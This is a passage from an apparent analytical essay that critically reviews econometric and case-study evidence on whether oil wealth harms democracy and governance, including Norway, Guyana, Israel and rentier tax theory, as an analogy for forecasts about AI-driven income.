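where m is the number of completed datasets. Suppose three of them give coefficients of −0.10, −0.15 and −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.04. The combined coefficient is −0.15, but its standard error is 0.07, because the answer depends on which values filled the blanks.

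Imputing missing data moved the results of two of the most influential studies in opposite directions. Ross's 2001 regression had left out many autocracies with little or no oil. Including them shrank the oil coefficient from −0.030 to −0.007, and adding controls for region shrank it to −0.003, which was no longer significant. Some of that drop may be due to a change in how income was measured. The coefficient on income fell from 0.920 to 0.000, with a standard error of 0.000, which suggests that the new regression used income in dollars where Ross had used its logarithm. Using dollars probably controls for income less well, and could make oil look less harmful by comparing rich oil states with poorer autocracies.

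Haber and Menaldo's regressions had the opposite problem. According to Lall, they lacked data on 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never democratised. (Their main regression covered 163 countries, so most of those autocracies were probably in it for at least some years.) Filling the gaps changed the oil coefficient from +0.055 to −0.045, which is not statistically significant. In Andersen and Ross's version, with its break at 1980, the net effect after the break went from −0.099 to

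−0.024 − 0.203 = −0.227

In that model, 5.9% of any gap closes each year, so a lasting $1,000 rise in oil income per person would eventually lower the democracy score by 0.227 ÷ 0.059, or 3.8 points out of 100. The same calculation without imputation gives 1.1 points.

Lall concludes that a political resource curse exists, but only since governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. This supports Andersen and Ross, but not independently, since it uses their model, their break year and much of the same data. Lall also counts Ramsay's estimates as support because they barely changed after imputation. But few of Ramsay's data were missing, and imputation doesn't fix his doubtful instrument.

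Multiple imputation also predicts missing values from the remaining data, so the imputed values will be biased if a dictatorship hides its accounts for reasons that nothing else in the dataset reflects. Lall acknowledges this and argues that the bias should be small, because democracy scores and several other variables predict well which rows have gaps. That argument is reasonable when a minority of rows are incomplete, but it is much less reassuring for the test using oil's share of state revenue, where the number of observations rose from 1,132 to 17,206, so 93% of the rows contain at least one imputed value.

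Lall's re-estimates of Ross's 2012 book also bear on a dispute about regions. In the version that treats Latin America separately, the coefficient for oil's effect on an autocracy's chance of democratising was +0.385 in Latin America (−0.432 + 0.817) and −0.432 elsewhere, so oil was associated with more democratisation in Latin America.

The other is whether oil brings down only poor democracies, as Ross argued. After imputation, doubling oil income raised the odds that a democracy would break down in a given year by about 9% in countries with incomes below $5,000 per person, and by about 10% in richer ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant. The second is about as large but much less certain, with a 95% range from 14% lower odds to 41% higher. The data therefore don't show whether oil endangers rich democracies such as the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies.

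### The same few dozen countries

The number of estimates in a meta-analysis exaggerates how much evidence there is. Of the 402 estimates in the working paper by Havranek and colleagues, 52 came from Brunnschweiler and Bulte's 2008 article, which used miscalculated growth figures. Three of the 33 studies were by Sachs and Warner. Havranek and colleagues got similar results when they gave every study equal weight, so no single paper produced their conclusion. But equal weighting doesn't make studies independent if they cover the same countries and years, such as Nigeria in the 1970s.

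If k estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With 402 estimates and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero when researchers reuse the same countries, decades and democracy scores. Havranek and colleagues allow for correlation between estimates within a study, but not between studies that share data.

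Few new cases are available. Andersen and colleagues put the number of countries in Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Asia that depend on oil and gas in the dozens. Adding years helps less than adding countries would, because Kuwait in 1995 is mostly the same case as Kuwait in 1994. Different countries aren't fully separate tests either, because many oil states nationalised their industries within a few years of one another and faced the same jumps in the world oil price.

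Oil may also have influenced which countries exist. The University of Virginia's *Prof. Waldner Publishes in PoP* describes an article in which Waldner and Smith make this argument about the Arabian Peninsula. If small monarchies with oil became independent states while similar monarchies without it were absorbed by larger neighbours, oil and monarchy would go together among the surviving states, even if oil had never stopped a monarchy from democratising. Every study that uses only existing countries would have this bias, and so would their average. Multiple imputation wouldn't help, because it fills in missing values only for countries already in the dataset.

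New oil states are rare. Guyana started producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that its politics have not changed in the fundamental ways that the political resource curse predicts. But Guyana is only one country, and it may be too early to see the effects there, since Tsui measured the effects of oil discoveries three decades after they happened.

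## Institutions in place when the resource is found

Some studies find that resources harm badly governed countries but not well-governed ones. Economists call this a conditional result. The best-known example is *Institutions and the Resource Curse* by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006). Sachs and Warner had asked whether resources slow growth by weakening institutions, and thought this mattered little. Mehlum and colleagues asked instead whether a country's existing institutions determine how resources affect it.

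### Producing or grabbing

The model is about people with the talent to run a business. Each can either produce goods or be a grabber, who spends their time trying to get hold of resource rent, for example through corruption. Producers also receive some of the rent, and institutions determine how much. The parameter λ is a producer's share of the rent relative to a grabber's. When λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent, and when it is 1, a producer gets as much as a grabber, so there is no point in specialising in grabbing.

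Suppose a country has 100 such people, all of them producing and each making a profit of $1 million. It also has $25 million of rent, or $250,000 each, so every producer gets $1.25 million in total. The first person to switch to grabbing would give up the profit and collect $250,000 ÷ λ. If λ is 0.3, that comes to about $833,000, and nobody switches. Now raise the rent to $60 million. A producer gets $1.6 million, but the first grabber would get $600,000 ÷ 0.3, or $2 million, so people start to leave production. In general, everyone keeps producing as long as

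λ ≥ rent ÷ (rent + total profits from production)

A country with more rent needs better institutions to meet this threshold, which is 0.2 with $25 million of rent and about 0.38 with $60 million.

Above the threshold, extra rent adds to national income. Below it, extra rent makes the country poorer, because the model assumes that firms are one another's customers. Each producer who leaves reduces demand for the other firms' goods, which lowers profits and drives out more producers. The lost production is larger than the extra rent. Without that assumption, the two would cancel out in a standard model of this kind, and national income would not change.

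### Where the harm stops

To test the model, Mehlum and colleagues used Sachs and Warner's own data on 87 countries and their growth from 1965 to 1990. They measured institutional quality on a scale from 0 to 1, as the average of ratings for the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government breaks its contracts. Their main regression is

growth = −14.34 × resources − 1.3 × institutions + 15.40 × resources × institutions + controls

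Resources are primary exports as a share of national income in 1970, so this is dependence again, with the denominator problem that comes with it. The controls are income in 1965, openness to trade and investment. Because of the term that multiplies resources by institutions, the effect of resources on growth differs between countries:

effect of resources = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutions

The estimated effect of resource exports on growth changes sign where institutional quality is 14.34 ÷ 15.40 = 0.93. Mehlum and colleagues count 15 countries above that level. In their published scores, which are rounded, 14 countries are clearly above it, and France and the United Kingdom are right at it. The table shows what the equation implies for a country whose resource exports are 10 percentage points higher as a share of national income.

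| Country | Institutional quality | Effect on yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 |
| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Ireland | 0.83 | −0.16 |
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 |
| Switzerland | 1.00 | +0.11 |

In this regression, good institutions remove the harm from resources but add almost no benefit. Even Switzerland's perfect score implies a gain of only about a tenth of a percentage point. Botswana grew by 5.7% a year, and Mehlum and colleagues use it as a leading example of good institutions overcoming the resource curse. But its score is well below their threshold, so their equation implies that resources should have slowed its growth.

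They also published several other versions of the regression, and the same division gives a threshold for each.

| Version | Threshold | Countries above it |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 0.93 out of 1 | 15 |
| Minerals only | 0.60 out of 1 | 33 |
| Without African countries | 0.99 out of 1 | 1 (Switzerland) |
| Rule of law as the only measure of institutions | 8.3 out of 6 | 0 |

The coefficients in the last row imply that resources slow growth even in a country with the highest rule-of-law score, 6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Mehlum and colleagues present this version as confirming their result. The harm does shrink as institutions improve in all four versions, although the estimate without Africa is not statistically significant. But this one contradicts their stronger claim that good enough institutions remove the harm altogether. The regressions give some evidence that institutions matter,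 but almost none about how good they have to be to prevent the harm.

### Politicians who hire their supporters

Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005), in *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, focus on politicians instead of entrepreneurs. Torvik is an author of both papers. In their model, the government owns the resource, and a politician facing an election decides how much to extract now and how much to leave for later. The politician can keep the money or use it to win votes.

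Voters would not believe a promise of cash after the election, since the winner would rather keep the money. An offer of a public job is more believable, because the incumbent hands out the job before the vote and would keep employing people from the same party or clan. A rival would fire these employees, so they have a good reason to support the incumbent. But they produce less than they would in a private firm, which lowers the economy's output.

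The politician also values future oil only if re-elected. With a 60% chance of re-election, a dollar of oil left in the ground is worth 60 cents to the politician, who therefore extracts it too fast. A lasting boom makes office more valuable, so the politician hires more supporters. That wastes labour, but it also makes re-election more likely, which slows extraction, so national income can rise or fall. If everyone knows the boom will be brief, the politician sells the oil now, has less reason to stay in office, and hires fewer supporters.

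In this model, the outcome depends on whether politicians can decide who gets a public job. Robinson and colleagues think that hiring on merit could remove the curse by itself. Elections alone would not, because the model gives the same results for a dictator who hires supporters to stay in power. "Good institutions" therefore means something different here than in Mehlum's model. If investors completely trusted a country's courts but the ruling party filled its ministries with supporters, Mehlum's model would predict a blessing and Robinson's might predict a curse. Robinson and colleagues (2014) later acknowledged an error in one of their equations but showed that a simpler model leads to the same conclusions.

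### Price booms in autocracies and democracies

Neither model explains whether a country stays democratic, and results on growth can't settle that question. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith 2013) studied countries that became resource-rich after 1950 and found that the discoveries raised income and education but weakened democratic institutions.

Caselli and Tesei's *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (2016) is the broadest test of whether existing democracies are safe from the resource curse. They identified the main export commodity of each of 131 countries (oil for 30, coffee for 11) and followed its world price from 1962 to 2009. They estimated the effect of a price rise on Polity scores separately for countries that were autocracies and democracies when the rise began. Their coefficients imply that doubling the price lowers an autocracy's score by between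 1 and 2 points out of 100. The estimate for democracies is slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

When prices rise, the scores of weak autocracies fall more than those of entrenched ones. Caselli and Tesei write that a 10% price rise lowers a weak autocracy's score by the equivalent of 8 points out of 100 in the long run, and a more consolidated one's by 4. Like the long-run gain that Brückner and colleagues reported, these figures assume the rise is repeated every year. A single 10% rise would lower the weak autocracy's score by about half a point.

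Caselli and Tesei again found no harm to democracies when they repeated the test on the half of their countries where the main commodity made up the largest share of the economy. This check matters because many democracies in the full sample barely depend on their main commodity, which is maize for the United States and pig iron for Japan. The result is fairly good evidence that ordinary price booms don't damage democracies, at least not in ways that the Polity score measures.

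It may not extend to very large windfalls. In their own model, whoever is in power leaves elections alone because the rent is too small to justify rigging them or repressing opponents. A small windfall doesn't change that decision, but a large enough one does. To explain Norway, they suggest that some countries' culture or history makes repression less effective or office less attractive, so it takes a larger windfall to reach the tipping point. This is possible, but a model that can give each country its own tipping point is compatible with almost any outcome, so Norway is no evidence for it.

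Tesei had earlier found with Brückner and Ciccone that higher oil prices make exporters more democratic. Caselli and Tesei suggest that the two results agree, because the biggest oil exporters tend to be the most entrenched autocracies, which respond least. A smaller loss of democracy in these countries could then have looked like a gain in the earlier comparison. This is a partial explanation at best, because that comparison also included countries that export no oil, which lose nothing when the price rises.

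### Twelve countries and their substitutes

Drago and Laine rely on a different study for their claim that democracy offers a way out. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) used the synthetic control method to estimate a separate effect for each of twelve developing countries. This method compares each country with a weighted average of countries that had no oil shock. A computer program chooses the weights so that, over the ten years before the shock, the average resembles the real country in its democracy score, income, schooling and several other respects. If the two had similar democracy scores before the shock and then diverge, the researcher attributes the gap to the shock.

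Masi and Ricciuti ran placebo tests to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. They pretended that each comparison country had experienced the same event in the same year, built a substitute for it too, and measured the gap. If the gap for the country that did experience the event is larger than nearly all of the placebo gaps, it is probably not due to chance.

The table converts their results to a scale from 0 to 100. "Latest" means the last five-year period they report, which is about 30 years after the event for most countries, 25 for Colombia and 15 for Kazakhstan.

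| Country and year of event | Average score in the ten years before | Latest actual score | Latest score of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Colombia, 1992 | 91 | 85 | 96 |
| Kazakhstan, 2000 | 32 | 20 | 35 |
| Mexico, 1977 | 20 | 90 | 81 |
| Sudan, 1980 | 18 | 32 | 71 |
| Viet Nam, 1975 | 13 | 15 | 81 |
| Cameroon, 1977 | 13 | 30 | 65 |
| Republic of Congo, 1984 | 13 | 30 | 70 |
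| Brazil, 1975 | 8 | 90 | 93 |
| Chad, 1977 | 7 | 40 | 64 |
| Tunisia, 1971 | 6 | 35 | 62 |
| Gabon, 1985 | 5 | 65 | 17 |

Drago and Laine summarise Masi and Ricciuti's study as finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is close to the study's own abstract, but its results are weaker than the summary in several ways.

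Masi and Ricciuti use the peak of oil discoveries, after which a country finds less and less, as the event, rather than the discovery of oil. They chose the peak because they think it depends more on geology and less on how hard companies search. They also tried the first giant discovery, but had enough data for only six countries. In India and Viet Nam, the gap opened only after the later peak.

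Nine of the twelve countries ended with a higher democracy score than before the event, though Viet Nam's rose by only 2 points. But Masi and Ricciuti found that many of the twelve became less democratic than their substitutes. The placebo tests support lasting harm in six countries: Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Sudan, Viet Nam and Kazakhstan. In Brazil the gap closed after about ten years, and in Mexico and Tunisia it was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

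India and Colombia, the states that avoided the damage, were the only two in the table that were strongly democratic beforehand. No other country in it scored above 32, so we can't tell from the study how much democracy is enough. Malaysia had averaged 85 before its peak, and Pakistan and Thailand about 45, but Masi and Ricciuti dropped all three because they couldn't build substitutes that matched them well. The study covers only developing countries, so it doesn't include Norway, which Drago and Laine discuss next as their example.

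The estimates can also depend on which countries make up the substitute. Viet Nam's is 36% Bulgaria and 30% Mali, which both became democracies in the early 1990s. Viet Nam remained a one-party communist state, and its 66-point gap with the substitute counts as harm from oil. Brazil's substitute is 83% Portugal, whose dictatorship fell in 1974, a year before Brazil's oil discoveries peaked. When Masi and Ricciuti removed Portugal, the estimated effect on Brazil turned positive.

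Gabon is the only country that did much better than its substitute. Masi and Ricciuti set this result aside because strikes and protests there in 1990 led to reforms that they consider unrelated to oil. They may be right, but the method treats political upheavals in Bulgaria, Mali and Portugal as a guide to what would have happened in Viet Nam or Brazil without oil, and those upheavals also had nothing to do with Viet Nam's or Brazil's oil.

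### Why Norway is one case

All these studies are meant to show what happens when a resource arrives in a country with good or bad institutions, but researchers mostly haven't measured the institutions before the resource arrived. The rule-of-law scores that Mehlum and colleagues used date from 1982, twelve years into the growth they were trying to explain. By then, raters could see how each country's economy was doing and may have thought better of governments whose economies were growing. Caselli and Tesei measured democracy at the start of each price change, when many countries had already been exporting the commodity for decades. In Masi and Ricciuti's study, Mexico's "before" period is the decade up to 1977, though Mexico was already a major oil producer in 1918.

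The date of the institutional scores matters because resources may have shaped the institutions that supposedly determine their effect. If oil had weakened a country's courts in the 1950s, a regression using later scores would attribute the harm to the courts. Mehlum and colleagues cite work by Boschini, Pettersson and Roine that used latitude and the share of people speaking a European language as instruments for institutional quality, and still found that good institutions reduce the harm. When the instrument was the death rate among early European settlers, the sample shrank and some estimates lost statistical significance.

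Robinson and colleagues give an example of the denominator problem. They note that as Congo's economy collapsed under Mobutu, little was left except mining and subsistence activities. Misrule like this slows growth and raises the resource share, so it could create the pattern in Mehlum's regression even if nobody grabbed any rents.

There are also very few strong democracies that found large resources late. Norway, Britain and Botswana would be on most lists, along with a few others. India and Colombia are doubtful additions, since resource rents were only about 2% and 7% of their economies before their discoveries peaked. If there were five clear cases and each had a 45% risk of breakdown, the chance that none would break down is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Five successes out of five therefore can't rule out a risk of nearly a half at the usual 5% significance level, and a single success is much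 weaker evidence.

Norway was also unlikely to become a dictatorship with or without oil. Suppose the yearly risk for a country like Norway is 0.1% and oil triples it to 0.3%. That would be a serious political curse, but Norway would still have an 86% chance of remaining a democracy for fifty years. We should therefore expect its democracy to survive whether oil is harmless to strong democracies or quite dangerous.

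A third factor, most obviously wealth, could explain both the good institutions and the good outcome. In Mehlum's data, Norway's income per worker in 1965 was about nine times Nigeria's. The regression controls for income only by allowing rich countries to grow faster or slower overall. It doesn't allow resources to have a different effect in rich countries, so if wealth protects them, that protection will show up in the estimate as an effect of institutions. India is some evidence against this explanation, because it was poor and stayed democratic, but oil was never a large part of its economy.

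The regression used Norway's resource exports in 1970, which were 10% of national income. They could not have included North Sea oil, because Norwegian production there began in 1971. Limits on the executive and an existing tax system are still plausible reasons for Norway's success. But Norway also had wealth and an educated population, and we can't tell from one country which of these another country could do without.

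### Gas in Israel, oil in Guyana

Two studies from 2026 examine individual democracies after a resource discovery. Lior Herman and Ariel Paz-Sawicki studied Israel, which found large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010. Paz-Sawicki summarises their work in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026). They interviewed 22 senior officials, regulators and industry figures, and identified 32 former public officials who had moved into the gas industry. Three of these former officials had been in charge of regulating competition, three had been commissioners for oil and gas, and one had been minister of finance and energy. Owners of the gas fields held shares in or did business with the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups.

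The industry sometimes lost. In 2011 the government raised taxes on gas and doubled the public's share of the profits, and it later limited exports. But in 2015, when the competition commissioner wanted to break up the gas monopoly, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90% of the gas. Several regulators who opposed the plan lost their posts. One interviewee called it a "small crack" that later spread across the civil service. In 2023 the V-Dem Institute, which rates democracies, stopped classifying Israel as a liberal democracy.

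Herman and Paz-Sawicki suggest that gas made existing trends worse, not that it caused this decline, and they list other causes, including the occupation of the Palestinian population and rising ultra-nationalism. Their evidence of lobbying is strong, but the evidence that lobbying over gas damaged democracy more widely is mainly that the lobbying came first. Hungary and Poland also became less democratic in the 2010s, though neither had found gas on this scale. It would help to know whether political interference in Israel started in the agencies that dealt with gas and spread later to others, or appeared in all of them at about the same time.

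The Israeli study's explanation is only a hypothesis, but it describes a kind of harm that the statistical work may miss. In its account, the harm came from companies that wanted to keep their profits, not from a government that no longer needed taxpayers. A country's Polity score may not capture such harm, just as it may not capture corruption in Brazilian towns. The finding that windfalls have no effect on democracies may therefore partly reflect what researchers chose to measure.

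Guyana had much weaker institutions when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Swenson and Schmoll report that V-Dem rated it far less democratic than Norway had been when it found oil, and about as democratic as Botswana when it found large diamond deposits in 1967. A political crisis began in December 2018, when Guyana's government lost a confidence vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government delayed it until March 2020. Officials then altered the results, and the government refused for five months to accept defeat. Oil production had started in December 2019, so the winning party would control a great deal of money.

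Swenson and Schmoll nevertheless conclude that oil was not the main cause of the crisis. The presidency goes to whichever party list gets the most votes, voting follows ethnic lines, and neither large party has been firmly committed to democracy. The party that clung to office in 2020 had rigged elections decades before anyone found commercial quantities of oil, and had refused to accept defeat in 1997 and 2001. Most of the 11 people they interviewed thought oil might have been an additional incentive, but that the crisis had other root causes. A ruling by the Caribbean Court of Justice and pressure from foreign governments ended it.

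The party's history is the most convincing part of this argument. It shows that the crisis could have happened without oil, though oil may still have affected how long the government held out. Swenson and Schmoll also looked for the usual signs of a rentier state and didn't find them. Police spending had grown more slowly than the total budget, and the share of workers in public jobs had barely changed, from 22% in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021.

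Swenson and Schmoll call Guyana a most-likely case, meaning that if the political curse doesn't appear there, it should be hard to find anywhere. Guyana fits that description in its ethnic divisions and the size of its windfall. But it was also a democracy when it found oil, its fields are offshore, and foreign companies run them, and some researchers expect all three conditions to offer protection. Swenson and Schmoll think that being a democracy probably helped. If oil harms only countries with bad institutions, Guyana is a borderline case, and the survival of its democracy so far fits that view about as well as it fits the view that oil hardly matters.

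The employment figures also end only about a year after the first oil. Oil revenue more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. In 2024 the government raised the limit on withdrawals from its oil fund and announced free university tuition, lower electricity bills and a one-off cash grant. The ruling party won a larger majority in 2025. Voters may have rewarded a government that shared the money, as they would in any democracy, but rentier theory would predict the same first steps.

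## Who collects the rent, and whether taxation matters

Oil money can only help a ruler who receives it. The AI forecasts assume that the state will collect a large share of the income from AI, and that people who no longer fund the government lose their influence over it. Researchers can test both assumptions on oil states, because governments' share of oil profits has changed greatly and some of these governments have kept taxing their citizens.

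### The takeovers of the 1970s

Until the late 1960s, a handful of large Western companies, sometimes called the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. According to Andersen and Ross, they controlled the local firms that pumped the oil, as well as the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's petroleum. One branch could sell oil cheaply to another, so that little profit appeared in the producing country, where the government took its share.

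The foreign oil companies' position weakened when demand outran new discoveries and the exporting countries began to bargain together through OPEC. Almost all oil exporters in the developing world then seized foreign companies' assets, and even governments that were reluctant to seize them won better contracts. In one study cited by Andersen and Ross, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The oil price also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so governments were keeping almost twice the share of a much larger profit.

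Andersen and Ross think this explains why oil shows no harm to democracy until about 1980. But the rise in the share can't explain it alone. Their measure of oil income is the value of what a country produced, whoever kept the money. Suppose that each dollar reaching the government does the same harm, h, and that the government's share of profits is s. The coefficient on oil income should then be proportional to

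h × s

Raising s from 0.50 to 0.98 would roughly double the coefficient, so about half of the later harm should already have been visible in the early 1960s. But the estimated effect before 1980 was slightly positive.

Andersen and Ross suggest that the finances of oil-producing autocracies passed a threshold in the mid to late 1970s. The takeovers also gave rulers more control over the money. Governments that had collected taxes and royalties from foreign firms could now sell the oil through their own national companies, which many rulers used to hand out favours and hide transactions. This could have made a dollar of oil money more useful to an autocrat than before.

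Andersen and Ross write that they "cannot prove" this explanation without more reliable data on nationalisation. An obvious test would be to compare countries that took over their oil early with countries that did so late, but they decided against using separate dates for each country because the transfers were so gradual. The takeovers also tended to come in waves. Mahdavi (2014) finds that nationalisation became substantially more likely once a first country had acted and reduced the risk of foreign retaliation. This helps researchers a little, because it means a country's own politics did not fully determine when it nationalised. But when most countries change within a few years of one another, it is hard to separate the effect of the takeovers from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

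### Private owners

If state ownership turned oil into a political problem, private ownership might avoid it. Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), in *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, a chapter of their book on the oil and gas states of the former Soviet Union, argue that researchers mistook one period for a general rule. Most studies of the curse covered the late 1960s to the early 1990s, when states owned most of the oil. Within a decade of the first takeovers in the early 1960s, more than three-quarters of petroleum sectors in the developing world were in state hands. (That is earlier than the peak of seizures in Andersen and Ross's data, and would leave a gap of more than ten years before the clearest harm to democracy appears.)

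Jones Luong and Weinthal's *Oil Is Not a Curse* separates ownership from control. A state may own its oil and run the industry itself, or own the oil and let foreign companies run the industry. Khanna (2016) lists Angola, Brunei, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that have transferred control, usually through contracts that divide the output between the company and the state. Private owners can be domestic or foreign. The book argues that ownership affects how a state taxes and spends through the cost of reaching and enforcing agreements, what the public expects to receive, and the balance of power between owners and officials.

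A government that runs the wells can take the money directly, so it has little need for clear tax rules. If domestic companies own the wells, the government has to tax them to get its share. It needs the companies to report their profits honestly, and they need predictable rates from it. Russia privatised much of its oil industry in the 1990s and later adopted a new tax code, which Jones Luong and Weinthal treat as evidence that private domestic ownership can lead to better institutions.

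Events in Russia soon made this example less convincing. In a thesis at Central European University, Boksay set out to retest the claim because a growing amount of Russia's resources had returned to state control. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that the rise in commodity prices after 1998 coincided with the recentralisation of power under Vladimir Putin, including renewed Kremlin control of national television. Private owners were too weak to prevent this, and some lost their companies.

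Ownership also depends on political institutions, because a ruler who faces few limits can take oil companies from their owners, which a more constrained ruler usually can't do. If countries with private oil have better institutions, the reason may be that those institutions protect the owners. There is also little statistical evidence on whether private ownership improves institutions. Khanna found no systematic knowledge of how private ownership of oil affects economic growth, and Jones Luong and Weinthal's main outcome is how states tax and spend, not how democratic they are.

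### How far rents replace taxes

In rentier theory, a government with enough oil money stops bothering to tax. Several estimates suggest that governments cut taxes only partly. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, cite a study of about thirty oil and gas producers by Bornhorst and colleagues, in which an extra percentage point of GDP in oil and gas revenue reduced other domestic revenue by 0.19 points. They also cite a study of US states by James, who found that an extra dollar of resource revenue led a state to

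- collect 25 cents less from other sources,
- spend 43 cents more, and
- save 32 cents more.

At the first of these rates, a government with oil revenue worth 20% of GDP would give up non-oil revenue worth about 4% of GDP. That is a noticeable tax cut, but most governments would still tax their residents.

Masi and colleagues tested whether the result depends on limits to the ruler's power, using data on 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. Their outcome was the share of non-resource tax revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and capital gains. These taxes are hard to collect, so a government that relies on them probably has a capable tax administration. They measured resources as a share of national wealth, using World Bank estimates of the future rent from each resource. They used a scale from 0 to 6 for how far laws and other institutions constrained the ruler.

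They found no effect when they combined all resources. But where rulers faced almost no constraints, the income-tax share fell with wealth from oil, gas, coal and minerals, which come from a few sites that a government can easily control, but not with farm and forest wealth. The table shows the estimated change in the income-tax share, in percentage points, when a resource's share of national wealth rises by one point. Bold estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level.

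| Constraints on the ruler | Oil, gas, coal and minerals together | Oil alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | **−0.61** | **−0.67** |
| 2 | −0.30 | **−0.50** |
| 4 | +0.01 | −0.34 |
| 6 (highest) | +0.31 | −0.18 |

Masi and colleagues conclude that constraints on the ruler neutralise the harm. The first column supports this reasonably well, since the estimate reaches zero at a score of about 4. In the second column, the estimate would reach zero only at a score of about 8, and the scale stops at 6. They write that the effect of oil vanishes at a score of 3, but their estimate there is −0.42 and still significant at the 10% level. At higher scores the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which does not show that oil has no effect.

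The harm is also small. Within a typical country, the share of wealth from oil, gas, coal and minerals varied by about 2 percentage points over the period. Even under an unconstrained ruler, a rise of that size would lower the income-tax share by about 1.2 points, from an average of 30%.

These results concern only the first half of the rentier argument, that oil money replaces taxes. The second half is that citizens who pay less tax demand less from their government. Some rulers seem to believe this, since McGuirk, cited by Masi and colleagues, found evidence that political elites with more resource rent enforce taxes less strictly to reduce pressure for accountability.

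### Non-tax revenue and the survival of governments

Morrison reports in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* that Ross tested two versions of the link between taxes and representation in 2004. One is that citizens demand a say when taxes rise, and the other is that they demand it when they get too little in return for their taxes. Ross found support only for the second. This matters for the AI forecasts because a government that taxed people less but cut their schools and hospitals even more would be giving them worse value for their taxes. On the second version, they should then demand more of a say, though they might not get it.

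Morrison's 2009 study looked at all the money a government can spend without taxing, including foreign aid, borrowing and the income of state-owned companies. This money covered an average of 27% of government spending in the countries with data. Morrison argued that it keeps governments of every kind in place, but for different reasons. Dictators fear a revolt by the poor, so they spend the money on poor citizens. Democratic governments use it to tax the rich less, because rich people who resent being taxed might stage a coup.

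The regression covered 104 countries between 1973 and 2001. An extra $1,000 of non-tax revenue per person, in 1995 dollars, multiplied the odds of a change of regime in the following year by

e^(−0.0007 × 1,000) = 0.50

Regimes changed in about 5% of the yearly observations, so halving the odds would reduce the typical yearly risk to about 2.6%. The effect was stronger in more democratic countries. Morrison also found that, as predicted, social spending rose in dictatorships and taxes on elites fell in democracies.

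If this is right, non-tax revenue should make democracies last longer, which is the opposite of what Drago and Laine fear. But the finding is weak evidence about oil. Morrison's measure correlates only weakly (0.18) with oil exports as a share of GDP, and non-tax revenue paid for 28% of government spending in Japan, which has almost no oil. Morrison concludes that the source of the money makes no difference, because aid, state companies and other sources all had a stabilising effect. But an extra $10 of aid per person lowered the odds of a regime change by about 16%, while the same amount from state companies lowered them by less than 2%.

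Reverse causation is another problem. Lenders and donors may cut off a government they expect to fall, and non-tax revenue would then drop shortly before the regime changed. Morrison used revenue from the year before and controlled for a regime's age and the country's past instability, which helps, but these controls can't fully capture what a lender knows about a government in trouble. Morrison also counts any three-point move in the Polity score as a regime change, the practice Wiens and colleagues criticised.

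### Oil and the fear of redistribution

Thad Dunning, a political scientist, had applied similar reasoning to oil in *Crude Democracy* (2008). He argues that oil has two opposing effects on democracy. It makes power more valuable, which gives rulers more reason to hold on to it and rivals more reason to seize it. But it also lets a democracy pay for public services while taxing the rich less, so the rich have less to fear from letting everyone vote. Dunning expects the second effect to matter most in countries where wealth outside the oil industry is very unequal, because the rich there would otherwise face the heaviest taxes.

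For example, suppose a country has 100 people, and its voters want $300,000 of public spending. The richest ten pay half of all taxes. Without oil, each of them pays $15,000. If the government receives $200,000 from oil, it needs only $100,000 in taxes, and each rich person pays $5,000. A coup that abolished those taxes would then save each of them $5,000 instead of $15,000, so it may no longer be worth the risk.

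Venezuela is Dunning's leading example. Oil income helped to sustain its democracy for decades while most of Latin America went through military rule. The theory also fits Lall's re-estimates, in which oil was associated with more democratisation in Latin America, the most unequal region, and with less elsewhere. But Latin America differs from the Middle East in many other ways, so the regional difference is only indirect evidence about inequality.

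Dunning's democratic effect depends on the money coming from somewhere other than the rich. A state that owns an oil field can spend the income without taxing any private fortune. If private investors own the AI companies, a government that wants the income must tax some of the richest people in the country. Those taxes might increase rich people's fear of democracy instead of easing it. They also would not count as non-tax revenue in Morrison's study.

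### Better revenue data and more direct tests

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, disagree with Morrison. They thought poor data had caused much of the dispute, so they assembled better data on government revenue and reran the tests. They found that resource wealth made both autocracies and democracies less democratic, instead of merely keeping them as they were. The effect was large, developed slowly, and came mainly from oil. They also found that changes in the sources of government revenue, rather than resource income as such, drove the effect.

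The two results may be partly compatible. A democracy that loses one point on the Polity scale has become less democratic, but Morrison would count it as stable. Prichard and colleagues' result is more worrying when applied to AI, because slow decay in democracies is close to what Drago and Laine predict.

Their finding that the source of revenue matters supports rentier theory, but it doesn't show that taxation itself protects democracy. If resources supply 70% of a government's revenue, other sources can supply only 30%. A regression on these shares can't show whether people are quiet because they pay little tax or because the government can afford to buy their support or pay more police. Revenue shares also have the denominator problem.

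Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, found that tax revenue is associated with more accountable government in the region, and that the link comes mainly from direct taxes, such as income tax. This fits the idea that people care more about taxes they notice paying. But the reverse may also be true, with people more willing to pay income tax to a government that already answers to them.

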